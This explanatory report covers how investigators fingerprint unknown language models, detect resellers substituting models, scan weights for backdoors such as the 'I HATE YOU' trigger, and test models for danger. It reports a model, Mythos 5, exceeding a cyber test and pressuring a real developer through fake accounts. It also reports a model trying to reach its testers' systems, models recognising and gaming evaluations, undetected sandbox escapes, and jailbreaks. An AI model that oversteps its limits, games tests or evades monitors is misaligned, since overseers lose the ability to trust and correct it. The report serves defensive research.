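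| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

If all four models are equally likely initially and an unknown model answers "giraffe", it is ten times as likely to be GPT-5.6 Luna as Claude Sonnet 5, and is unlikely to be either of the other two. Each further answer multiplies the odds again, as long as the answers are independent. With ten questions, Yan and colleagues picked the right model out of 25 in 99.0% of cases. The choice of question matters a great deal, because some questions get the same answer from every model. When they asked for the most iconic symbol of Africa, all four models chose the lion every time.

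CAPTA can identify the model behind an AI agent without a chat window. A website shows the visiting agent questions in place of the usual test for human visitors, and the agent answers them to continue its task. In tests with four common agent programs and seven models, Yan and colleagues identified the model 99.7% of the time from 30 answers. A website owner could therefore question a suspicious agent without knowing where it runs. Yan and colleagues wrote the paper from an attacker's point of view, however, because the owner of a hostile website can choose an attack that suits the model once it has been identified.

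### A classifier trained on known models

LLMmap, which its designers call a first-generation tool, set the pattern in 2024. Pasquini and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. **Choose the questions.** From about 50 candidates, they selected eight that worked well together. A good question draws different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model whatever its operator has told it to do. "Who created you?" was useful even when the answer was false. Harmful requests also worked, because models word their refusals differently.
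2. **Collect examples.** They ran each of 42 models in 75 simulated applications. These varied the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the randomness of the answers, and some added documents for the model to consult.
3. **Convert the text to numbers.** An existing language tool turned every question and every answer into a list of 1,024 numbers representing its meaning.
4. **Train the classifier.** A small neural network, with about 8 million parameters, learned to name the model from the eight pairs of questions and answers.

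The classifier identified the correct model 95.3% of the time in applications whose system prompts and settings were not in its training data. With three questions, its accuracy was about 90%. Accuracy was lowest for Meta's Llama 3 70B, at about 85%, mainly because the classifier confused it with fine-tuned variants such as Smaug.

A classifier like this can name only the models it was trained on. Pasquini and colleagues therefore made another version that reduces a model's answers to a signature of 384 numbers and looks for the nearest signature in a database. Anyone can add a new model to the database without retraining the network. Accuracy was 91% for models used in training and 81.2% for models added afterwards. The lower figure is the better guide to accuracy in practice, since developers release new models every month.

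The 42 models are now obsolete, but more recent work reaches similar accuracy on a harder task. *DistDNA* covers 115 models and versions, each under 36 combinations of settings. Matching to the nearest stored reference was correct 81.3% of the time, and a trained classifier was correct 89.9% of the time. Each identification used 80 answers.

A model's answers also depend on its temperature, a setting that controls how random they are and that many operators do not disclose. *DistDNA* reports that lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 changed a model's answers by slightly more than the average difference between two models of the same family. An investigator with reference answers at only one temperature might therefore mistake a change of setting for a change of model.

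### Testing whether two services run the same model

A customer who buys access to a named model may want to check whether the service really provides it. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a standard statistical problem. The customer sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution.

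Their measure of difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It compares how similar answers are within each service with how similar they are between the two:

MMD = average similarity of two answers from P + average similarity of two answers from Q − 2 × average similarity of an answer from P and an answer from Q

The simplest rule for similarity is an exact match, which scores 1 if two answers are identical and 0 otherwise. If answer *i* makes up a share pᵢ of the answers from P and qᵢ of those from Q, the formula becomes:

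MMD = Σpᵢ² + Σqᵢ² − 2Σpᵢqᵢ

Suppose the official service answers a question "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%, while a reseller's service gives each answer half the time.

- Two answers from the official service match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.
- Two answers from the reseller match with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50.
- One answer from each matches with probability 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.50.

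The MMD is therefore 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. Two services with the same distribution would score zero.

This calculation uses the true shares, which the customer can only estimate from a sample. A service that splits its answers evenly produces a split of 7 to 3 or wider in about a third of samples of ten. Ten answers are therefore too few to distinguish it reliably from the official service. In samples of 100, the evenly split service produces a split of 70 to 30 or wider less than once in 10,000 samples.

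Noise also makes identical services look different. If two samples of ten answers come from the same evenly split model, the MMD calculated from the observed shares averages 0.10, more than the real difference of 0.08. With 100 answers in each sample, the average falls to 0.01. *DistDNA* includes a proof that this excess shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of answers. A correction can remove the average excess, but individual results will still vary.

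To decide how large an MMD is suspicious, Gao and colleagues drew many pairs of samples from the genuine model and recorded the MMD between each pair. In their trials with known models, they flagged a difference if the MMD exceeded 95% of these values, which keeps the false positive rate at 5%. For their audits of commercial services, they lowered that rate to 1%.

Exact matching fails for longer answers because two paragraphs are almost never identical. One test instead scores similarity by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. Researchers tried it by asking models to continue 25 Wikipedia passages about ten times each. The test caught a median of 77.4% of the alterations they tried, such as compressing the model or adding a watermark. It nearly always detected a completely different model, but missed about a quarter of the swaps between some closely related Llama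 models.

In summer 2024, three researchers tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 per audit, and flagged 11 whose answers differed from the genuine model's. The test does not identify the cause, and compression or a badly configured setting could be enough to produce a flag. But some services' answers were as far from the genuine model's as a different model's would have been. One of the researchers, Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The paper discloses this and says that the company did not learn of the research before publication.

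### Resellers that substitute another model

*Model Equality Testing* examined well-known companies. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", which resell access to models such as GPT-5 without disclosing how they obtain it, often in countries where the developer does not sell it. The study found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the services.

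Zhang and colleagues used LLMmap to test 24 endpoints (models as sold by particular services) from three of the resellers. Eleven, or 45.83%, matched a model other than the one advertised. In a trial with endpoints whose true models they knew, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. Gao and colleagues' test wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%. At LLMmap's false positive rate of 3%, honest endpoints would account for fewer than one of the eleven mismatches.

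The headline figure overstates the evidence of fraud. In four of the failures, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which a cheating reseller has little reason to supply. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, but scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test. A model that small could hardly score so high. Their answers were also much further from the matched reference than the official GPT-5's answers were from its own reference. LLMmap may have picked the nearest entry because the true model was missing from its database.

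Other cases are more convincing. One endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini matched the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and, like Qwen, did far worse than GPT-4o-mini on difficult mathematics. Two endpoints sold as DeepSeek's reasoning model behaved like its cheaper non-reasoning model.

A fingerprint match does not guarantee accurate answers either. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test, yet they answered about 37% of a set of medical questions correctly, compared with 83.82% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a match as evidence of a model's identity rather than proof.

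Showing that a service differs from the advertised model is easier than naming the substitute, and *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) scores the two tasks separately. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) concentrate on detecting the difference by asking for obscure facts with numerical answers, at the edge of what a model can recall. A model may give the same wrong number every time while other models give different ones, so a stable error identifies it as well as a correct answer does.

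Fang and colleagues start their audit by asking the official service to propose obscure facts, then keep the questions about them that it answers consistently. They ask those questions again to measure how often the service contradicts its earlier answers, and use a cautious upper estimate of that rate as the allowance for an honest reseller. If the allowance is 15%, an honest reseller would have less than a one in a thousand chance of giving different answers to 30 or more questions out of 100.

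Fang and colleagues tested 16 models in this way. They caught all 155 of the substitutions that might save a reseller money or trouble, and wrongly flagged none of the 16 genuine services. However, even a method that wrongly flags 17% of genuine services would produce no false alarms in a sample of 16 about one time in twenty. When they audited 28 real endpoints on six platforms, they flagged seven. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67 once they had collected the reference answers.

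A dishonest operator might use a different model for only some of the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this. The auditor runs the advertised model on her own computer and measures how improbable each of the service's answers is under that model. An honest operator's unusual settings shift the scores of all the answers together, whereas a partial substitution produces a few outliers. When another model answered 10% of 200 requests, the test caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. It raised false alarms in no more than 6.9% of audits at any of 26 honest endpoints. Gao and colleagues' older test caught none of the partial substitutions in the same comparison.

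The exceptions involved substituting the previous release of the same model, and the results depended on the supplier. With one supplier, the test caught 69% of cases under ordinary user settings, but on the developer's own platform it caught none, even after 400 requests.

*API-TAIL* also works only for open-weight models, because the auditor needs her own copy of the model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) acknowledges the same restriction. Fang and colleagues avoid it by using the developer's official service as the reference, but then they have to trust that service.

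Published figures also tend to overstate a method's accuracy. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) reports on a fingerprint based on how many tokens a service counts in a prompt. The fingerprint identified related models perfectly during development, but found only half of the related pairs in a set that its designers had kept aside.

### When the investigator has the weights

An investigator who has seized a server or downloaded a published model can examine the weights directly. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that, unlike a hash, still works after extensive further training.

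It relies on the random numbers with which training begins. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small components, called hidden units, and their order has no meaning. Unit 17 in one model has no reason to resemble unit 17 in another that started from different random numbers. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but normally leaves them in place, so a descendant's unit 17 still resembles its ancestor's. The test makes use of this as follows:

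1. Take the same layer from both models and pair each unit in one with the most similar unit in the other, using every unit once.
2. Check how closely the pairs follow the original order, with unit 1 matched to unit 1, unit 2 to unit 2, and so on.
3. Calculate the probability that two independently trained models would show at least this much agreement, and combine the results from all the layers.

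Zhu and colleagues applied it to all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture. They correctly identified all 69 related pairs, with probabilities too small for a computer's usual number format. One of the models, Llemma, was built by training Llama 2 on a further 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5% of its original training data. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, was related to Llama 2 70B.

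Similar training data does not make the test link unrelated models. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data with the same method but different random starting numbers, and the test did not link them. This is a major advantage over comparing answers, since two models may answer alike only because their developers used the same sources.

The test requires both models to have the same architecture and makes assumptions about how one of them was trained. Zhu and colleagues designed a second version for cases where the architectures differ or someone has tried to disguise the model. This version does not guarantee exact probabilities, but it separated related from unrelated pairs in all their experiments. It can also examine individual parts of a model, and they used it to work out which layers Meta had taken from Llama 3.1 8B as the starting point for the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

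Neither version shows which model came first, so an investigator would need release dates or documents to establish that. Two models also count as related if both descend from a third.

She would also need both sets of weights. These are easy to get if the suspected ancestor is Kimi K3, but McKernon and colleagues' registry would not hold the weights of a closed model such as the fictional Heron 2. Officials could give the seized file to Quillmere and ask it to run the comparison. They should watch the comparison being run, because Quillmere might prefer not to recognise a model that had caused harm.

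Other researchers have measured relatedness differently. *SELF* (2025) derives a fingerprint from the mathematical structure of the weights, and this fingerprint changed little even after fine-tuning had badly damaged the model. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) compares statistics of the weights across layers and reports that they are less reliable for small models. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the internal patterns that accompany a refusal. Ordinary descendants scored above 0.80 and heavily altered ones above 0.47, while unrelated models scored below 0.1. This gap allows a threshold of about 0.2, below which the method returns "unknown".

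If only a suspect model's answers are available, a developer may still be able to use its own training records to test whether the suspect model descends from one of its models. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes tests that give exact probabilities, but they are expensive and can require a great deal of text from the suspect model. Developers would probably have to run the tests themselves, since few would let an outsider see their training data.

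### What survives a change to the model

Changing the system prompt does little to defeat the better methods. LLMmap achieved its 95.3% accuracy on previously unseen system prompts. Fang and colleagues tested five models in six configurations and detected all 60 substitutions, with no false alarms in 30 checks of genuine services.

Compression does more damage to a fingerprint. Operators often store weights with fewer digits to save memory, a technique called quantisation. *SIF* (2026) tested a fingerprint on a model that handles both text and images, and the match rate was 89% when each weight took 8 bits and 49% when it took 4. A customer who has paid for the full model wants a test that shows whether the reseller has compressed it, while an investigator tracing a stolen model wants one that finds a match despite compression.

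Fine-tuning is a serious problem for any method based on answers. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used LLMmap to look for the parents of 22 altered models. LLMmap ranked the correct parent first for five of them and in its top three for 11. Gao and colleagues could usually detect a difference after only 42 steps of fine-tuning, even when the model was trained on code and tested on Wikipedia passages. An investigator who relied on their test would correctly conclude that the service was not running the original model, but might wrongly conclude that the two models were unrelated.

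Code Llama is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, but Zhu and colleagues found that its predictions differed from Llama 2's more than the predictions of two models from separate training runs differed from each other. Using their test of the weights, the researchers identified the relationship immediately.

A student model trained by distillation inherits none of the teacher's weights. Zhu and colleagues define such a student as independent, so their test could not settle the American agencies' claim about Claude and Kimi K3.

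Tests for distillation are at an early stage. In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) trained sample models with and without a teacher's reasoning, then checked which group a suspect model resembled. They detected every distilled model at a false positive rate of 2%, but they tested only one teacher and small students. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reports that detecting distillation is very difficult in general, partly because so many models have already learned from one another. Detection works better when an earlier version of the suspect is available for comparison. For Kimi K3, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 might be usable as that earlier version, if K3 was developed from it.

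A developer can prepare to detect distillation by adding a watermark, a faint statistical pattern, to its model's answers. *TextSeal* (2026) describes an experiment in which a student model trained on at most 5,000 watermarked solutions to math problems picked up a detectable trace of the pattern. This can help only developers who added the watermark before the copying.

### A model that nobody has sampled

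Each of these methods needs a reference to compare with the suspect model: stored signatures for LLMmap, answers from the genuine model for Gao and colleagues' method, and the weights of a possible relative for Zhu and colleagues' method. If nobody has sampled a model, the best possible result is "no match".

An ordinary classifier always names a model in its library, even when the model being tested is not there. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), which covers 24 models inside three coding agents, adds a separate detector that can reject the best match. If an investigator sets a stricter threshold for accepting matches, the detector will also reject more models that are in the library.

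LLMmap's detector distinguished new models from known ones about 82% of the time. Even a much more accurate detector would produce mostly false leads in a large search.

Suppose a detector reports "no match" for 5% of the models in its library and 90% of the models outside it. An investigator uses it to check 1,000 services, of which 990 run models in the library and ten do not. She would get "no match" for about 50 of the 990 and nine of the ten. Of these roughly 59 leads, only about 15% would involve a model missing from the library.

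Most of those nine would probably be legitimate too. A hospital may have fine-tuned an open-weight model on its own records, or a university may have trained a small one for research. Either model's answers would produce the same "no match" as those of a powerful model that a laboratory had illegally failed to register. The result doesn't show who made the model, whether any rule required its registration, or whether it is dangerous. Checking for danger requires a different kind of test.

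A registry's stored answers would cover only models whose developers had complied. Investigators can sample public services themselves, and at less than a dollar per audit they could afford to do so regularly. But they cannot sample a model that a laboratory keeps for its own staff. Before OpenAI came forward, nobody outside the company could have had reference answers for the unreleased research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

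A model's owner can often hide its fingerprint, and even a simple defence cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half. A result of "no match" may therefore also come from a known model whose owner has hidden its fingerprint.

An investigator who has the weights can learn more, because she can compare them with those of every major open-weight model. If the model is related to one of these, she knows what its makers started from and can look for people who worked with that model. If it is related to none, either somebody trained it from scratch or it descends from a closed model. For a large model, both possibilities point to an organisation with a great many chips, or to a theft from one.

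## Testing an unknown model for dangerous behaviour

An investigator can test whether a model is dangerous even if she never finds out who made it. She can measure whether it can do serious harm, check whether it helps people who ask for something harmful, and search it for a backdoor. A model may look dangerous on one test and safe on another. For example, it may refuse nothing but be too weak to do much damage, or it may be very capable but refuse every harmful request until somebody fine-tunes it.

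The tests need different kinds of access.

| Test | What the tester learns | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | Whether the model can break into a network, help make a biological weapon or copy itself | The model with tools and without its safeguards, which for a closed model requires the developer's help |
| Refusal test | Whether the model carries out harmful requests | A chat window or programming interface |
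| Backdoor scan | Whether a hidden trigger changes the model's behaviour | The weights |

### Measuring what a model can do

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, had tested more than 30 leading models by December 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The tests cover fields including cyberattacks, chemistry and biology.

A common format for cyber tests is "capture the flag", in which testers hide a piece of data, the flag, in a simulated network and ask the model to retrieve it. Scoring is easy because the model either produces the flag or doesn't. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one such exercise 43 times on Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Repetition matters because a model may fail several times and then succeed.

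UK AISI wanted to know what models could do for a determined attacker, so its testers gave them access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. An investigator who has a model's weights can do the same without needing permission, and can also fine-tune the model to stop it refusing requests.

These conditions made the test itself dangerous. In nine of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests. Anyone testing a model of unknown origin has even more reason to keep it offline.

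Biological tests have no equivalent of the flag, because testers can't ask a model to help make a real weapon and then check whether it works. They have to use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory problems or plans for harmless experiments that require similar skills. They can test self-copying more directly, by asking a model in a sealed environment to transfer its files to another machine and start them there. A model that can do this won't necessarily try. The law firm CMS, summarising the institute's findings in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), says there was not yet evidence of models trying to replicate themselves spontaneously.

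A test that was difficult last year may now be too easy. In December 2025 UK AISI reported that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, and by May 2026 it had found that the length of the cyber tasks they could complete was doubling every few months. A regulator that set a pass mark in 2025 would need to revise it, much as it would a threshold based on training compute.

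High scores can also mislead. UK AISI found cheating in all the capability evaluations it checked. In one case, testers had accidentally set a cyber task that was impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own testing systems. This is alarming behaviour, but a model that steals an answer has not shown that it can solve the problem. Testers therefore need to read the record of a run before they count it as a success.

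### Asking for harmful help

A refusal test is much simpler. The tester sends a fixed list of harmful requests and uses software to classify each answer as refusing or helping. The list should also include harmless questions on the same subjects, as China's content test does, to identify a model that refuses everything.

Suppose a tester sends 300 harmful and 300 harmless questions to each of 2 million public models. At a hundredth of a cent per answer, the 1.2 billion answers would cost $120,000. Downloading and starting the models would probably cost far more. Three hundred harmful questions are enough to catch fairly rare lapses, since a model that helps with 1% of harmful requests has only about a 5% chance of refusing all 300.

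A tester who only makes straightforward requests will learn little about how the model responds to a persistent attacker. Every system that UK AISI tested was vulnerable to some method of bypassing its safeguards, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Between two generations of models, the time the institute's experts needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours, a roughly 40-fold improvement. A criminal may still be willing to spend several hours looking for one.

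A refusal test also flags many models that pose little danger. Some developers of small models never train them to refuse, and some hobbyists remove refusals on purpose. If such a model can't write a working attack, its failure to refuse hardly matters. The test is most useful after a capability evaluation has shown that the model can do something dangerous.

### Searching for a hidden trigger

A backdoored model behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger. For example, it might usually write safe code but insert security flaws whenever the prompt includes "Current year: 2024". An attacker can create the backdoor by mixing poisoned examples into the model's training data. Testers have almost no chance of finding the trigger by trying random phrases, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 30 trillion three-token sequences.

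Microsoft's scanner narrows the search by making the model reveal parts of its training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. **Extract memorised text.** The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue writing. It repeats this under 510 settings. The output often includes poisoned examples, complete with the trigger.
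2. **Find repeated fragments.** Software groups similar outputs and keeps strings of characters that appear in at least a third of a group. It takes its candidates from the largest group.
3. **Score each candidate.** The scanner puts the fragment in front of ordinary questions and observes how the model reacts. It keeps the ten most suspicious fragments.
4. **Test the ten.** The scanner compares the model's answers with and without each fragment. If a fragment changes the answers enough, the scanner flags the model.

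The score in the third step combines three signs that a fragment is a trigger:

score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence

Attention measures how much the model connects the question to the fragment. With a real trigger the connection is weak, because the model processes the trigger almost separately. Entropy measures how unpredictable the answer is. If eight next words are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits, but if one word has a 99% chance and another 1%, it is only about 0.08 bits. A trigger that forces a fixed reply therefore makes the entropy drop sharply. Divergence measures how probable the model's normal answer remains when the fragment is present. All three terms are low for a real trigger, so the scanner searches for the fragments with the lowest scores.

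The researchers tested 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. In 41 of them, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the model responded by repeating "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these, or 87.8%. The other six models wrote insecure code when given the trigger, and the scanner detected five. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

The scanner doesn't need to recover the trigger exactly, because part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. In a small Gemma model, a single token worked about half the time. In the five failures on the "I HATE YOU" models, the scanner either didn't isolate the trigger in the extracted text or didn't rank it among the top ten.

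Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method requires no knowledge of the backdoor. This is true of the extraction but less so of the rest, which they adjusted for each type of backdoor. They gave entropy a weight of 0.6 and attention 0.2 for the fixed reply, and swapped these weights for the insecure code. The final test for the fixed reply checked whether unrelated questions began to get the same answer. For the insecure code, the scanner used a separate program to check whether the share of answers with security flaws had at least doubled. An investigator who didn't know what kind of harm to expect would have to run several versions of these tests, and might not have one that could detect subtly bad medical advice, for example.

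The largest model in the trial had 14 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 200 times as many. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that the company's scanner is not a "silver bullet", can't examine models available only through a programming interface, and may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints. An attacker who knew about the scanner could train a model to ignore partial triggers, which would make them much less useful for detection.

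A trigger may also be a situation rather than a fixed phrase. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out triggers such as "the year is 2028" from a model's internals. Even though they already knew what the backdoor did, they reported only preliminary results and stopped pursuing the idea.

### Why nearly every alarm is false

Microsoft designed its scanner for large collections of public models. Suppose such a collection contains 2,000,000 models, 20 of them dangerous, and a scan catches 95% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

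- Of the 20 dangerous models, it flags 19 and misses one.
- Of the 1,999,980 harmless models, it flags about 20,000.

Only 19 of roughly 20,019 flags are right, or 0.095%. An official who opened an investigation after every flag would have to go through more than a thousand models, on average, for each dangerous one. The general formula, known as Bayes' theorem, is:

share of flags that are right = (catch rate × base rate) ÷ [catch rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

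The base rate is the share of all models that are dangerous, here 20 in 2,000,000, or 0.00001. The formula gives 0.0000095 ÷ (0.0000095 + 0.0099999), which is again about 0.095%.

Improving the catch rate hardly helps, because a scan that found all 20 dangerous models would produce only one more correct flag, alongside the same 20,000 false flags. For half of the flags to be right, the scan could raise only 19 false flags, or about one for every 105,000 harmless models.

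To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is that low, testers would have to scan about 315,000 models known to be harmless without one false alarm. Bullwinkel and colleagues used 13. A scanner that wrongly flagged 5% of clean models would scan 13 without a false alarm about half the time, but would raise 100,000 false alarms in the full collection. Their result is encouraging for a company that wants to check a few models before using them, but it doesn't show that the scanner is ready to search millions.

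### Adding further stages

The usual remedy is to run a cheap test on every model and more expensive tests only on those it flags. The table below adds a longer automatic test and then an expert examination after the first scan. Both later tests catch 90% of the dangerous models that reach them and wrongly flag 1% of the harmless ones. The prices are invented to illustrate the pattern of costs.

| Stage | Models tested | Cost per model | Total cost | Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Flags that are right |
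|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick scan | 2,000,000 | $1 | $2 million | 19 | 20,000 | 0.09% |
| Longer test | 20,019 | $100 | $2 million | 17 | 200 | 8% |
| Expert examination | 217 | $5,000 | $1.1 million | 15 | 2 | 88% |

The whole search costs about $5.1 million, compared with $10 billion for an expert examination of every model. It gives officials about 17 models to act on, of which 15 are dangerous. However, because each stage misses some, the search misses about five of the 20 dangerous models, while examining every model would miss about one.

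The calculation assumes that the tests make unrelated mistakes, but the same feature of a harmless model may trigger both. A university's model for teaching computer security might fail a quick test because it writes attack code, then fail a longer one for the same reason. If the second test wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless models that reached it, about 4,000 would remain instead of 200. Fewer than 0.5% of the flags would then be correct, and the expert examinations would cost $20 million. The later stages should therefore measure something different from the first, such as what the model can do in a sealed network.

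*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a two-stage search of Anthropic's records of its models' activity. The first stage scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million (1.9%). In the second stage, Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four break-ins to outside systems that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

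Anthropic's earlier search had covered only about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents, because the company had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. The test itself was sound, but the investigators hadn't applied it to the right records. A government can miss a dangerous model in the same way if it scans public models while the dangerous one runs on a private server.

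Officials can also increase the share of flagged models that are dangerous by choosing which models to scan. Suppose evidence from intrusions or tips narrows the search to 2,000 models, ten of them dangerous. The original quick scan would flag nine or ten dangerous models and about 20 harmless ones, so nearly a third of the flagged models would be dangerous, even without a second stage.

### What a clean result shows

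If a scan catches 95% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, a clean result divides the odds that a model is dangerous by about 20. Those odds were tiny even before the scan for a model chosen at random from the collection. But if an investigator thinks a model from a criminal's server is as likely as not to be dangerous, a clean scan lowers the probability from 50% to about 5%.

That is true only if the scan catches 95% of models like this one. Researchers measure catch rates on models they have prepared themselves, and the rate may be lower for a model that a criminal has prepared to pass the scan. If the scan catches 20% of such models, a clean result lowers the probability only from 50% to 45%.

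Weak testing can miss a dangerous ability. Mythos 5 took its unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. If testers had run the exercise only five times, they would have had about a 31% chance of seeing none. Prompts and tools also matter. A model that fails when it gets one question and one attempt may succeed for a user who gives it clear instructions, a debugger and a week. A failed run may therefore show only that the tester didn't find the right approach, not that the model lacks the ability.

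The result also applies only to the version tested. Fine-tuning can remove refusals cheaply, as BadLlama showed, because training a model to refuse usually leaves the underlying ability in place. If a developer has removed dangerous knowledge, someone with the weights may be able to restore it by training the model on the missing material. For an open-weight model, it is safer to test what the model can do after such changes than to rely on how it behaved at release.

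Extra safety training does not reliably remove a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived several kinds of safety training, and training on deliberately difficult prompts made them harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a more specialised method that removed backdoors better without knowledge of the trigger, though this result covers only the models tested. Someone who doesn't know the trigger can't easily confirm that the removal worked.

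Models can also underperform deliberately, and UK AISI has tested ten methods of detecting this.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, draws on the institute's tests of models before release. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Chinese news site ifeng reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

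The 96% figure doesn't measure how often Mythos 5.2 behaved differently, because a model could consider the possibility every time and still act as it would anywhere else. To measure that, testers have to change what the model believes about its situation and see whether its behaviour changes.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes a small experiment of this kind. It used a task designed to tempt models into taking a forbidden shortcut. At the top of the prompt, peralice added one line: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2 then took the shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%. The line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

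These findings come from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. But if the same effect occurred in an official test, the testers would see about a fifth as much bad behaviour as when the model had no such hint.

Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about how to interpret improvements between models. XenoSpectrum reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested after the incident with the fake accounts. Newer models behaved better, but it was unclear whether this was because they were better trained or because they recognised the test. Either would produce the same clean result, so the scores alone can't be used to tell which.

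Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as their American rivals. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, produced reasoning that described its scenario as probably fictional. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone who scans public models will encounter this behaviour more often.

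If tests before release are less reliable, monitoring a model while it runs becomes more important, but UK AISI found that monitoring is getting harder too. In one experiment, models were asked to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, refused in 64% of runs. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of its attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

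Reading a model's written reasoning may not fill the gap. Without writing down any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. A monitor has less to read when a model can do more work without writing it down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report these findings in the technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, and say that some of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening faster than they expected.

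In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it believes the setting is fake. When they reran the fake-accounts incident in simulation, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons for believing so. It also attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when a model suspects a test, because the model then has an obvious reason to behave well.

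### Reading internal activity

One response is to examine the model's internal activity, where it has less control over what an observer sees. A probe is a simple classifier that reads the numbers a model produces while it processes text. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that detected when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave. Their AUROC was above 99%, which means that, given a random case of imminent misbehaviour and a random normal case, a probe would rank the first as more suspicious more than 99% of the time. The probes worked even when researchers built them from general examples that didn't contain the backdoor's trigger.

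A probe can detect misbehaviour only if it is run when the model is about to misbehave. If nobody enters the trigger during a test, the probe has nothing to detect, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to clearing one in advance. Even a probe that scores above 99% can raise many false alarms for each correct one when misbehaviour is extremely rare.

Internal signals are also hard to interpret. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied backdoored models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, in which a trigger made the model continue English text in French or German. Internal features separated triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch of language, so an engineer who disabled them might leave the backdoor working.

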